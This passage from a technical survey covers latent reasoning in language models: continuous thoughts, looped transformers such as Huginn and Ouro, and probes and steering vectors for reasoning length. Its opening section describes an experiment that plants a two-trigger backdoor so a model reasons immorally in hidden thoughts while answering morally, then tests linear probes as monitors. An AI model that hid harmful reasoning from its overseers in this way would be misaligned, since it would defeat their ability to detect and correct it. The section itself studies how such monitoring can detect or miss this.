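The training data, called MoralChain, contains 12,000 social situations from an earlier collection of moral stories. For each one, GPT-4o wrote two chains of five reasoning steps. One is about the relevant social norm and ends in a moral action. The other is about deception and harmful options, and can end in a moral or an immoral action.

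Ramjee added two trigger tokens to the vocabulary. He trained the model to reason immorally when the arming trigger was present, but still to give a moral answer unless the release trigger was there too. The Coconut curriculum then replaced the written reasoning steps with continuous thoughts. The last column of the table shows how often the finished model gave a moral answer on 1,000 test situations.

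| Triggers in the prompt | Reasoning in training | Answer in training | Moral answers, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Moral | Moral | 94.2 |
| Arming only | Immoral | Moral | 91.7 |
| Release only | Moral | Moral | 93.8 |
| Both | Immoral | Immoral | 12.4 |

An observer could hardly tell the armed model from the normal one by the answers alone. The detector is a probe that takes a single thought as input. It multiplies each number in the thought's vector by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability that the model is armed. Ramjee trained a separate probe for each of the six thoughts.

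Ramjee trained the probes on prompts with both triggers and prompts with only the release trigger, two groups whose answers differ. He then tested them on prompts with only the arming trigger and prompts with no trigger, where the answers are nearly always moral. A probe that had only learned to predict immoral answers would fail this test.

| Thought | Accuracy on the training comparison, percent | Accuracy on the new comparison, percent |
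|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.2 | 89.4 |
| 2 | 96.8 | 84.7 |
| 3 | 95.1 | 78.3 |
| 4 | 93.4 | 71.2 |
| 5 | 91.2 | 64.8 |
| 6 | 88.7 | 58.3 |

Guessing would score 50 percent. Ramjee concludes that the model plans something harmful in its early thoughts and suppresses it in later ones, so monitors should watch the early thoughts.

A simpler explanation is that the probe detects a trace of the arming trigger in the thoughts, whatever the model is reasoning about. This could produce a high score because the two kinds of prompt in both comparisons differ only in whether they contain that token. The trace might also fade as the thoughts move further from the prompt, which would produce the same decline. Ramjee designed the comparison to rule out detection of the release trigger, but it doesn't rule out detection of the arming trigger. A useful control would be a third token that appears just as often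 in training but has no effect on the reasoning.

It is also unclear whether the thoughts contain any immoral reasoning. Ramjee defines the model as armed if adding the release trigger makes its answer immoral. A model could meet that definition by responding to both triggers when it writes its answer, without using its thoughts. This is a real possibility, given how little Coconut on GPT-2 relies on its thoughts on ProsQA. Swapping thoughts between armed and normal runs would test it.

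Even if the probe does detect harmful reasoning, its 89.4 percent accuracy is too low for monitoring rare events. If one prompt in a thousand armed the model and the probe made both kinds of error equally often, it would raise about 118 false alarms for every real case it caught. Ramjee also cautions that harmful reasoning may look different when it arises without deliberate training, and that larger models may spread the signal more widely.

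### Would thoughts stay readable without written examples?

The models in these decoding studies learned from written solutions, and none had more than eight billion parameters. Both Cywinski's team and Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that this may be why their methods worked. CODI and Coconut also train the model to write out its steps, so it already has a hidden state for "the next token is 8" and can easily reuse that state to store an 8. A model that learned latent reasoning during pretraining, or only from rewards for correct answers, might not store an 8 in that form.

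The evidence on model size is mixed. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found verified solutions about as often for CODI on Llama as on GPT-2, within eight points. For Coconut, the rate was up to 49 points lower on Llama. However, Coconut on Llama also needed less than a quarter of its thoughts, so its vectors may have held fewer steps rather than the same steps in a form that is harder to read.

The logit lens may also work less well on larger models, which usually have separate matrices for input and output. In small models that use one matrix for both, a hidden state that predicts "8" resembles the embedding of "8", so feeding it back is close to feeding in "8" itself. Chang and colleagues found that latent reasoning helped much more in models with a shared matrix.

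Researchers know less about how training on outcomes affects whether people can read the thoughts. In the Switch model, Yang and colleagues apply reinforcement learning only to the probabilities of the text tokens and thought markers. The latent vectors still change, because the same weights produce them, but nothing in the reward favours vectors that decode to words. In Kshirsagar's chess model, the thoughts were nearly identical for every board before and after reinforcement learning, so there was little in them to read. HybridAgent's thoughts stayed close to words after reinforcement learning, but Zou and colleagues had frozen the component that keeps them close.

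FLaRe offers the most direct evidence. In its second stage, Ouali and colleagues trained the model on new questions with answers but no written solutions. The share of questions with readable thoughts rose slightly, from 46.0 to 48.6 percent. But when thoughts were swapped between two questions the model had answered correctly, the share of answers that followed the swapped thought fell from 91 to 76 percent. The thoughts stayed readable while the answers came to depend on them less, though the two figures cover somewhat different sets of questions. The test was also mild, because the training kept using decoded solutions as targets, which helped keep the thoughts readable to the decoder.

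Probes and patching could still work on a model whose vectors the logit lens can't decode, because they don't require a thought to resemble a word. But the researcher has to know what to look for. Cywinski's team could average the vectors for "16" because they knew which problems had 16 as an intermediate result, and Ramjee could label thoughts as armed because he had put the trigger in the prompt. If a model developed its own way of solving a problem, or a harmful aim that nobody had planted, researchers would have no such labels.

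## What does running the same layers repeatedly add?

Recurrent depth sends the hidden state back through the same layers at the same token position, whereas a continuous thought moves on to the next position. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) notes that every pause token or Coconut thought lengthens the context, while loops don't.

The loop runs at every token, including those in the prompt and in any written chain of thought, so a looped model needs no thought markers and can still write out its reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which reportedly uses looping, does this. Developers can train a looped model on ordinary text, with each pass processing all positions in parallel.

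### What looping saves

Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from the Chinese company Boss Zhipin, runs through its 22 layers twice. The machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka counts this as 44 layer applications, with the 23rd reusing the first layer's weights. ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs through its 48 layers four times, for 192 layer applications. At five serial operations per layer, the figure given in *13 Arguments*, Ouro performs 960 serial operations per token, compared with 470 for Qwen3-235B, which has about ninety times as many parameters.

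Looping saves the memory that extra weights would take up. It doesn't reduce computation, because running 22 layers twice takes about as much computation as running 44 different ones, and training has to send gradients back through both passes. It also doesn't save space in the cache, where a model stores attention data for earlier tokens. The first layer receives a different hidden state on each pass, so it produces different data to store.

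*Nanbeige4.2-3B* (Nanbeige LLM Lab, 2026) reports that sharing one cache between the two passes halved the cache size, but the model consistently gained less from looping, so the team kept separate caches. Training the loop from scratch worked much better than adding it to a finished model. More than two passes brought little further improvement, slowed training considerably and made it less stable.

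The extra memory matters most on small computers, where a compact model would otherwise be attractive. In *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon*, Halloran (2026) ran the model on a laptop chip with 32 gigabytes of shared memory. It handled prompts of 4,096 tokens but ran out of memory at 8,192. Feeding in the prompt 256 tokens at a time raised the limit to 11,231. Halloran says the second pass through the layers doubles the peak memory that attention needs, but didn't test an unlooped model for comparison.

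### From Universal Transformers to Huginn

The idea goes back at least to the Universal Transformer of 2018, which applied a single layer repeatedly and could use a different number of steps for each token. After each step, a small trained function gave each token a halting probability, and the model stopped updating a token once its probabilities added up to more than a threshold. If the function gave 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 and the threshold was 0.99, that token would stop after the third step. The model also had a maximum number of steps, and a "ponder cost" in the training loss discouraged unnecessary ones.

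Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, brought recurrent depth to a much larger language model. Their model, Huginn, has 3.5 billion parameters and trained on about 800 billion tokens. It has only eight layers. Two entry layers, the prelude P, turn the text into vectors. Four layers form the loop R, and two exit layers, the coda C, turn the result into next-token probabilities:

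e = P(x)

s₀ = random noise

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1, …, r

p = C(sᵣ)

Here x is the text, s is the hidden state and r is the number of loops. With 32 loops, a token goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

On every pass, a learned matrix combines e, the prelude's encoding of the text, with the previous state before the four layers run. Geiping and colleagues compare this to gradient descent, which starts from a guess and uses the data at every step to improve it. If the loop received e only at the start, the final state would depend on the starting state. Starting from random noise and supplying e on every pass encourages the model to reach the same result from any starting point.

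Each training batch runs for a random number of loops. The average is 32, but most batches get fewer and a few get many more. This prepares the model for whatever number a user later chooses. Backpropagation covers only the last eight loops, which limits memory use. The prelude still learns from every batch because its output enters each of those loops.

The first two large training runs failed. In the first, the hidden states for all the tokens in a text became nearly identical, since every loop mixed them further. In the second, the model learned to ignore the incoming state, so 32 loops predicted text no better than one. The third run succeeded after the team changed the normalisation steps and lowered the learning rate.

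Huginn can also stop early, although nobody trained it to. After each loop, the program compares the new next-token probabilities p with the previous ones q using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p log(p/q)

The loop ends when this value falls below 0.0005. With two possible tokens, a shift in their probabilities from 59–41 to 60–40 would give about 0.0002, so the loop would stop. A shift from 57–43 to 60–40 would give about 0.002, so the loop would continue. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, early stopping lowered the score only from 5.63 to 5.56.

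### Which tasks gain from more loops

The table shows Huginn's percentage accuracy on four multiple-choice tests where guessing scores about 25%. SciQ covers science facts, the two ARC tests contain school science questions, and MMLU spans many academic subjects.

| Test | 1 loop | 4 loops | 8 loops | 16 loops | 32 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 47.1 | 84.8 | 91.5 | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 34.9 | 57.2 | 66.1 | 68.4 | 69.9 |
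| ARC-Challenge | 24.1 | 23.0 | 32.5 | 34.4 | 38.2 |
| MMLU | 23.6 | 23.3 | 24.9 | 29.2 | 31.4 |

With more loops, scores on simple recall level off early, while scores on harder tests keep improving. Geiping and colleagues also report that HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely ending to a passage, needs only about eight loops, while GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval benefit from more. But their main table shows the HellaSwag score rising from 45.1 percent at 8 loops to 65.2 percent at 32. A difference in scoring may explain the discrepancy.

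The number of useful loops also depends on how much text the model has to consider. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy stopped improving after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt had no worked examples, after about 20 with one example, and after 32 with 25 to 50 examples.

On GSM8K, Huginn scored 42.1 percent with 32 loops and zero with one. It wrote out its reasoning in both cases, so the loops supported the written steps rather than replacing them. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of looping, because Huginn rarely ran with so few loops in training. A fairer comparison is with a twin model that the team trained without looping. After each was trained on 180 billion tokens, the looped model scored 10.2 percent and the twin scored 2.2 percent.

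Even in that comparison, the looped model uses far more computation. Training Huginn took nearly as much computation as training a 32-billion-parameter transformer would. Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language* contrasts Huginn's 28 percent on GSM8K, in a test without worked examples, with about 4 percent for OLMo-7B, a model twice its size. But Huginn's training data included a lot of mathematics and code, and a later version of OLMo-7B reached 27 percent without loops.

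### Learning when to leave the loop

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, introduced Ouro, which has 1.4 or 2.6 billion parameters and trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. It loops its whole stack, up to four times, and receives the text only at the start. Its stopping rule is part of training. After pass t, a small exit gate reads the hidden state and gives a probability λₜ of stopping there. The probability of stopping at exactly pass t is

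pₜ = λₜ × (1 − λ₁) × … × (1 − λₜ₋₁)

and the last pass gets whatever probability remains. Suppose the gate gives 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 after the first three passes. The probabilities of stopping at each of the four passes are then 0.10, 0.36, 0.27 and 0.27. The model adds them up and exits once the total reaches a threshold that the user sets. With a threshold of 0.5, it would exit after the third pass, when the total is 0.73.

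A gate trained only to reduce prediction errors tends to learn to always choose the last pass. Later passes usually predict a little better at first, so the gate assigns them more probability. They then receive more of the training signal and improve further, which raises their probability again. ByteDance's researchers prevent this by rewarding the gate for spreading its probability over the passes. In a second stage, they freeze the rest of the model and train the gate to continue only when another pass would reduce the error by more than a small amount.

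The gate's practical value is limited so far. Raschka notes that the released software computes all four passes before it selects one, so an early exit saves no computation. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) reports that attempts at reinforcement learning on Ouro brought only limited gains, partly because fast text-generation software expects every token to take the same number of passes.

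The two Ouro models match ordinary models of about four and eight billion parameters on most benchmarks. Four passes through the larger model's 2.6 billion parameters take at least as much computation as one pass through eight billion, so looping saves memory rather than computation. In controlled experiments, Zhu and colleagues found that looping didn't help models memorise more facts, since models with and without loops both stored about two bits per parameter. The looped models were better at combining facts, for example to answer questions that take several steps.

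Mixture-of-Recursions, another 2025 design, uses a router to decide how many passes each token gets. The router is a small learned component that reads the token's hidden state, so the same word can get one pass in one sentence and three in another. In one version, the router sets each token's number of passes at the start. In the other, it selects at every pass which tokens continue, and tokens that leave the loop don't return. Raschka reports that an ordinary transformer did best at the smallest size tested, 135 million parameters. At larger sizes, Mixture-of-Recursions caught up and often did better when training budgets were small, but several of the designs performed nearly equally at the largest budget.

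### Looping on an equal budget

Most of these comparisons give the looped model more computation than the model it is compared with. *SMELT* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University, ByteDance and elsewhere, compares looped and non-looped models with the same computation per token, number of parameters and cache size. It uses mixture-of-experts models, whose layers each contain many small feed-forward networks called experts. A router sends each token to eight of them, so adding experts adds parameters but hardly any computation.

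For example, one of the ordinary models has 12 layers, vectors of 1,280 numbers and 192 experts per layer. Its looped counterpart runs the middle six layers twice, for 18 layer applications. To offset the extra six, the researchers shorten the vectors to 1,056 numbers. This makes every expert smaller, so they raise the number of experts to 288 to restore the parameter count. Changes to the attention heads keep the cache about the same size.

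The researchers trained 16 such pairs, the largest with 54 billion parameters, and fitted a curve for each design that predicts error from the amount of training computation. They estimate that a looped model trained with 10²⁰ arithmetic operations saves 6.8 to 10.0 percent of the computation an ordinary model would need to do equally well. At 10²¹ operations, the estimated saving is 14.7 to 18.0 percent, though the 95 percent intervals stretch from 8 to 28 percent. The researchers caution against extending the curves to training runs thousands of times larger. Among the types of text tested, the saving was greatest for code, at 20.4 percent, and smallest for web pages, at 14.8 percent.

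Earlier work found that looped models do worse than unlooped ones on equal terms. *SMELT* cites a study by Schwethelm and colleagues of models without experts, in which r passes through a layer were worth only about r^0.46 different layers, or about 1.4 layers for two passes. That result is compatible with *SMELT*'s because the looped models in the study also had fewer parameters, a difference *SMELT* avoids by adding experts.

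Two passes worked better than three or four in *SMELT*'s tests, because each further pass required a narrower model. Nanbeige's developers also chose two, and *SMELT* cites a third group that did the same. Huginn's 32 loops are unusual for a model meant to be efficient. On an equal budget, looping seems to help when it makes a model moderately deeper, which falls far short of the long silent reasoning that Huginn's design allows.

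### Feeding the final state to the next token

Looping leaves one of the transformer's limits in place. After any number of passes, only the chosen token carries the final hidden state back to the bottom of the stack. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, remove this limit by sending the final state along with the token. The next input is

W_H h ⊙ σ(W_G e)

where h is the previous position's final hidden state, e is the embedding of the token it produced, and W_H and W_G are learned matrices. The function σ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The token therefore controls how much of each part of the hidden state gets through.

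The design passes a hidden state from one position to the next, as Coconut does, but the model still produces a token at every step. Generating a token takes one run through the layers, so it requires less than one percent more computation than usual. But training takes several passes over the same text, each using the states from the previous pass, as in *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers*.

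Training with multiple passes takes a lot of compute, so three-quarters of the training uses a single pass. When the team trained the rest with two passes, the model became unstable when the feedback ran longer than it had in training. Using three passes for 3 percent of the training fixed this, and the model's error stayed flat through 30 rounds of feedback. The researchers don't know why three passes are enough.

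The table compares instruction-tuned models with one billion parameters. Scores are percentages, and the HumanEval score is the chance that at least one of three attempts works. Training the feedback model took as much compute as training an ordinary model on 512 billion tokens.

| Model | Training tokens | GSM8K | MATH500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 400 billion | 68.4 | 46.4 | 44.9 |
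| Ordinary | 1 trillion | 70.1 | 47.4 | 50.0 |
| Full-bandwidth, feedback off | 400 billion | 67.9 | 46.0 | 46.5 |
| Full-bandwidth, feedback on | 400 billion | 71.0 | 45.4 | 47.2 |
| Full-bandwidth, feedback on, prompt read twice | 400 billion | 71.8 | 48.4 | 47.6 |

When the model read the prompt twice, it beat an ordinary model trained on two and a half times as many tokens on both mathematics tests, but not on programming. Before instruction tuning, feedback also shortened the model's written reasoning on MATH500, as expected if the hidden state carried some of the intermediate results. The effect weakened after tuning. Wang and colleagues suspect that the tuning examples, which came from ordinary models, trained the model to write out every step again.

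Two papers from November 2026 continue this work. In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, each training update uses either one pass or two, chosen at random. *Attention Latent Feedback* gives the next position results from inside the layers as well as the final state.

### What happens from one pass to the next

*Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, the 2025 study of Huginn's arithmetic, found no clear sign that the looped model works through a problem one step per pass, as a written chain of thought does. The researchers could read different things depending on which layer of the loop they decoded, and the results swung back and forth from one layer to the next.

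Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) describe several later studies in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*. Wang and Reid (2026) could decode Ouro's states directly. They also built a more elaborate lens that treats the loop as one long stack of layers, but it failed at the boundaries between Ouro's passes and worked for only about two passes in Huginn. Blayney and colleagues (2026) found that each layer of Huginn's loop settles into its own fixed state, but Ouro's layers don't. This may explain the swings in the 2025 study, since the layers can still differ from one another after the loop as a whole has stopped changing.

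Olszowiec and colleagues compared eight looped models, reading their states only at the end of each pass, where the model would normally output its result. They counted a state as settled if its last changes were less than a quarter the size of its first ones. They also recorded the pass after which the most likely token no longer changed. The table gives percentages of tokens.

| Model | When the loop receives the text | State settles | Token final after the first pass |
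|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | At the start | 10–19 | 76–89 |
| Ouro-2.6B | At the start | 93–96 | 76–89 |
| LoopUS-1.7B | At the start | 98–100 | 33 |
| Parcae and Rec-OLMo | On every pass | 98–100 | 76–89 |
| Huginn | On every pass | 98–100 | 33 |

In most of the models, the first pass usually determines the next token, and later passes mainly increase the model's confidence in it. LoopUS needs a second pass, after which 96 percent of its tokens are final. Only Huginn's predictions settle gradually, taking 8 to 11 of its 16 passes before 90 percent of its tokens are final.

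These averages probably understate what the later passes contribute, because much of any text is easy to predict and one wrong number can make a whole solution wrong. If 80 percent of tokens are final after the first pass, later passes still change about 20 tokens in a 100-token answer.

More passes through the layers can also make predictions worse. Olszowiec and colleagues ran Ouro for six passes, though it was trained with four. The base models predicted the next word of a prompt best at the third or fourth pass, and the smaller one's accuracy then fell from 60.5 to 58.0 percent. The versions tuned for reasoning did best at the first or second pass on most tests. The team measured predictions only on the prompts, so these results don't show how well the models solve problems after each pass.

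The researchers also found little sign that looping changes the model's predictions more on harder problems. In every model, the number of times the most likely token changed differed by less than 0.08 per token between the easiest and hardest levels of the MATH problems. The exception was Huginn on plain arithmetic, where the number rose from 1.3 to 1.7 as the operands grew from one digit to three. Geiping and colleagues had found that Huginn used about 3.5 more loops on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics. They interpreted this as a sign that the model adapts to the task, but moral scenarios differ from mathematics in much more than difficulty.

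Geiping and colleagues plotted the paths of Huginn's states in a few dimensions and found that the states for many tokens move towards a fixed point. Others circle around one, such as the state for the "3" in a problem about a 3-egg omelette, and some drift steadily in one direction. The researchers suggest that the circles could help with arithmetic and that the model could use the drift to count loops. They didn't alter these paths to see whether the answers changed.

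*SMELT* tested models on closing nested brackets after a few solved examples and identified the attention head that mattered most for the task. On the first pass through the 1.6B model, this head put 60 percent of its attention on the token that opens the text, where heads often put attention that isn't needed elsewhere, and 24 percent on the answers in the examples. On the second pass, it put 2 percent on the opening token and 85 percent on the answers. Across the looped layers, the second pass attended to many of the same tokens as the first and changed the hidden state in a similar direction, but by a larger amount. This looks more like refining one step than moving on to the next.

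## Where in a model is the length of its reasoning set?

A model that writes out its reasoning continues until it generates a special end-of-thinking token, and then it writes its answer. The number of reasoning tokens isn't specified in advance, and may be 80 for one question and 8,000 for the next. At every step, whether the model continues reasoning or generates the end-of-thinking token depends on the hidden state, so researchers have looked there for what determines the length.

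### Subtracting short reasoning from long

The usual way to find a length direction is to collect hidden states from long and short reasoning, average each group, and subtract one average from the other. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers. If the average is (2.0, 1.0) for long reasoning and (1.0, 0.5) for short reasoning, the length direction is

v = (2.0, 1.0) − (1.0, 0.5) = (1.0, 0.5)

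Steering then adds a multiple α of this direction:

new h = h + αv

A hidden state of (1.4, 0.9) becomes (1.6, 1.0) with α = 0.2 and (1.2, 0.8) with α = −0.2. If v works as a length direction, the first change lengthens the reasoning and the second shortens it.

However, the subtraction captures everything that differs between the two groups. Long reasoning tends to come from harder questions, and contains more self-checks and hesitation. Any of these could contribute to v.

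Researchers also vary the method and the models. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) takes the difference within each matched pair of fast and slow reasoning, then computes the first principal component, the direction along which those differences vary most. *S3-CoT* (2026) looks for a length direction in general models such as Llama 3 8B as well as in reasoning models.

### ThinkEdit weakens the heads behind short reasoning

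*ThinkEdit* (Sun, Yan and Weng, 2025) starts from a weakness in models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which are smaller models trained on reasoning that R1 wrote. On the hardest MATH problems, their accuracy was about 20 percent lower when the reasoning was very short. This is surprising because short reasoning would be expected to go with easy questions, and therefore with high accuracy.

To find the direction, they had the models solve 1,000 GSM8K training problems and kept the responses with more than 1,000 or fewer than 100 tokens of reasoning. They ran each question and its reasoning through the model again and recorded the hidden states at two points in every layer, after the attention step and after the feed-forward network. They averaged the hidden states over the tokens of each response, then over the responses in each group, so that long responses didn't count for more than short ones.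 Subtracting one group's averages from the other's gave two directions per layer.

The team then steered all layers at once with α between −0.08 and 0.08, in models with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Reasoning length changed in the expected direction in all three models. To locate the effect, they steered one layer at a time on GSM8K, with α set to 1 or −1. The middle layers produced the largest changes.

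This test somewhat favours the middle layers, because a change there can affect many later layers, while a change near the top can affect only a few. The directions may also differ in size from layer to layer, so the same α may not make as strong a change in every layer.

Next, they looked for the parts of the model that produce short reasoning. The attention step in each layer consists of several heads, each of which gathers its own information from earlier tokens and adds a vector to the hidden state. For each head, Sun and colleagues averaged the vectors it added during short reasoning and measured how far the average pointed towards "short":

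score = −(average output · v̂)

Here v̂ is the length direction rescaled to a length of one, which is about (0.89, 0.45) in the example. A head with an average output of (−1, 0) would score 0.89. Only a few heads, mostly in the middle layers, scored high, and the team selected the top 2 percent.

They then edited each selected head's output matrix W:

new W = W(I − v̂v̂ᵀ)

I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and the second term removes the part of the head's output that lies along the length direction. An output of (−1, 0) becomes (−0.2, 0.4), which is at right angles to v. The edit changes about 0.1 percent of the model's parameters, and the model then runs without any steering. It removes pushes towards both shorter and longer reasoning, so a head that pushes towards longer reasoning on some questions loses that influence too.

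The table shows accuracy in percent before and after the edit, averaged over ten runs.

| Test | 1.5B: before / after | 8B: before / after | 14B: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.2 / 83.3 | 82.3 / 89.0 | 90.8 / 93.5 |
| Elementary mathematics from MMLU | 68.5 / 86.2 | 96.0 / 96.1 | 95.1 / 96.5 |
| MATH, easiest level | 93.0 / 93.9 | 93.5 / 94.1 | 96.3 / 96.5 |
| MATH, hardest level | 75.5 / 74.9 | 85.5 / 85.9 | 90.3 / 91.2 |
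| MATH500 | 82.2 / 82.7 | 87.3 / 87.6 | 91.5 / 91.8 |

The average gain is 2.4 points, but it would be 1.3 without the smallest model's result on elementary mathematics. On that test, Sun and colleagues found that the unedited model sometimes ignored the multiple-choice format and wrote a direct answer. The main comparison also doesn't include an edit of randomly chosen heads, which would show how much the gain depends on which heads are edited.

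The gains were larger among the shortest 5 percent of responses, averaging 5.4 points. On the hardest MATH problems, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on these responses rose from 78.6 to 95.6 percent, and their average length rose from 618 to 791 tokens.

Extra length doesn't seem to fully explain the gain in accuracy. On GSM8K, the accuracy of the same model's shortest responses rose from 88.9 to 97.1 percent, while their length grew only from 73 to 93 tokens. Across all responses, average length rose by about 3.5 percent in the two larger models and fell by 6.7 percent in the smallest, which also became more accurate overall.

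The length direction may also partly capture the difference between outlining a solution and carrying it out. In one of the paper's examples, a problem asks what percentage of a dance class of 20 takes hip-hop. When the researchers steered the 8-billion-parameter model towards short reasoning, it listed instructions, such as finding 20 percent of the students and subtracting them, without calculating anything until its final answer. When unsteered, it worked out each number as it went.

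### Predicting the length before the first word

ThinkEdit's direction comes from reasoning the model has already written. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (Sheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead examines the token that opens the reasoning, when the model has read the question but written nothing.

They trained a linear probe to predict the number of reasoning tokens from the hidden state at this position:

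predicted length = w · h + b

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b, and it penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to memorise its examples. The team trained the probe on nine-tenths of the MATH problems and tested it on the rest, using QwQ-32B and R1-distilled Qwen models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The correlation between predicted and actual length exceeded 0.8 and was highest in the later layers. An R1-distilled Llama reached about 0.85. A correlation of 0.8 means the probe accounts for about 64 percent of the variation in length.

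Sheng and colleagues conclude that the models plan how much to reason. But a hidden state that only reflected how hard a question looks would also predict the length of reasoning well, because harder questions usually get longer reasoning.

The team's steering vector has the same ambiguity, because they built it from difficulty rather than length. MATH problems have five difficulty levels. For each of levels 2 to 5, the researchers took the average hidden state at the opening token and subtracted the average for level 1. In the two-number example, the result might be (0.2, 0.1) for level 2 and (0.8, 0.4) for level 5, which points the same way but is four times as large.

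The four real vectors showed this pattern. In the layer where they agreed best, their cosine similarities were around 0.99. Some similarity is expected because all four were computed by subtracting the same average, but four unrelated averages of equal spread would give only about 0.5. The vectors also grew with difficulty, roughly in proportion to the extra reasoning tokens each level required. The researchers therefore describe the vector's size as the model's planned amount of reasoning.

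They averaged the four vectors and added λ times the average to the hidden states. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that were not used to build the vector.

| Model | λ = −0.2 | λ = −0.1 | No steering | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 959 | 5,659 | 7,428 | 7,902 | 7,785 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,022 | 5,251 | 6,998 | 7,876 | 8,380 |
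| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 886 | 3,910 | 6,366 | 5,927 | 5,137 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 266 | 1,613 | 5,881 | 6,810 | 7,274 |
| QwQ-32B | 6,490 | 7,368 | 8,088 | 8,763 | 9,863 |

Subtracting the vector shortened the reasoning in every model. Adding it had a smaller effect, and in the 14-billion-parameter model it also shortened the reasoning. On the mathematics tests, the length of the final answer after the reasoning hardly changed, so the vector doesn't just change how much the model writes overall.

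These results show that the vector can change the length, but not that the model sets the length at the start. The researchers steered at every layer and every position, so the intervention continued throughout generation. A direct test of planning would change the hidden state only at the first token. If the model had stored a plan there, the whole response should still get longer or shorter.

### The end-of-thinking token

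Sheng and colleagues also found that subtracting the vector raised the score that the output layer gives to the end-of-thinking token, and adding it lowered that score. The scores for randomly chosen tokens and for the token that ends the whole response changed much less.

They then tested whether this score alone explains the change in length by multiplying it by a constant. On MATH500, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model normally wrote about 3,400 tokens of reasoning and a 390-token answer. With the score doubled, it wrote about 1,000 tokens of reasoning and a 5,800-token answer, as if it had kept reasoning after the token meant to stop it. Its accuracy fell from 92.2 to 56.2 percent. Doubling the score barely affected the four other models. Multiplying it by 0.8 left all five unable to finish properly, with accuracy near zero.

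The researchers infer that the change in the token's score is a result of planning, not its cause. But multiplying the score imitates steering poorly, because it changes a high score more than a low one. A factor of 0.8 therefore has the largest effect when the model is about to stop. Adding a constant equal to the shift that steering produces would be a closer match.

They also report that adding the vector raises the scores of words that often introduce rechecking, such as "Wait". But the largest increase they list for "Wait" is less than one ten-millionth, which is too small to mean much.

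### How far along is the model?

In *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025) looked for a signal that changes as the model writes. They labelled each reasoning token with its relative position, so token 300 of 1,200 gets 0.25 and the last token gets 1. They then fitted a linear regression that predicts this number from the last layer's hidden state:

predicted progress = θ · h

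They call the fitted vector θ the thinking progress vector. The data came from two R1-distilled models, a Qwen with 32 billion parameters and a Llama with 8 billion. Each model generated five responses to each of 30 problems from MATH500 and 30 from GSM8K, and the test problems were separate from the training problems. The predictions rose fairly steadily from the start of the reasoning to the end, and a small neural network did no better than the regression. A recurrent network that processed the hidden states in order made smaller errors, and it also worked on GSM8K after training only on MATH500.

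The predicted progress sometimes drops in the middle of a response, often when the model starts to check its answer by another method. A token counter would never go down, so the prediction reflects something about the content. It could partly reflect wording, since "Okay, so I have this problem" belongs near the beginning of a response and "So, the answer should be 720" near the end.

*Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) sorted positions into ten equal bins and found that linear probes could predict the bin from the current hidden state, though less well in long responses. Adding the hidden states from the end of the prompt, where Sheng and colleagues found planned length, didn't consistently improve the predictions. Either the current state already contains whatever the prompt's states could add, or the model estimates its progress without using a plan.

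Eisenstadt and colleagues then added αθ to the last hidden state to raise the predicted progress. On a problem about seating eight people around a table when three of them want to sit together, the unsteered Qwen model was still rechecking its answer after 2,048 tokens, while the steered one answered correctly after 806. On GSM8K, with a prompt that also asked for concise reasoning, steering cut the Llama model's average token count from about 500 to under 350.

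They take this as evidence that the progress vector is an active control signal. The place where they added it makes that hard to establish. Only the output layer reads the last hidden state, and it computes each token's score as uᵢ · h, where uᵢ is that token's row in the output matrix. Apart from any normalisation, the steered score is

uᵢ · (h + αθ) = uᵢ · h + α(uᵢ · θ)

Because the added term is the same at every step, steering here works much like a constant bonus for some tokens and a penalty for others, perhaps favouring "So" over "Wait". It could shorten the reasoning even if the model did not use an estimate of progress.

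### One direction or several?

These experiments suggest three quantities that a model might represent. Planned length should stay fairly constant through a response, progress should rise from start to finish, and readiness to stop should be high only near the end. The methods above tend not to distinguish them. At token 500, a 1,000-token response is halfway through, while a 5,000-token response is a tenth of the way through. A direction that separates these two responses could represent either planned length or progress.

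A cleaner comparison would vary one quantity at a time. Token 500 of the short response and token 2,500 of the long one are both halfway, so the difference between them should reflect planned length. Tokens 200 and 800 of the same response share a planned length but differ in progress. For readiness to stop, researchers could compare places where the model stops after stating an answer with places where it keeps going. They would extract all three directions from the same layer of the same model, then steer with each one and check whether it changes what the other two are supposed to control. Measuring the angles between the directions wouldn't be enough to show that they act separately, because two directions at right angles can still influence the same later computation.

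Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues made a comparison of this kind in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (November 2026), but with confidence in place of planned length and progress. They studied three 32-billion-parameter models at the points where the model proposes an answer. In about 87 percent of responses, the model proposed the same answer several times before stopping and never proposed a different one.

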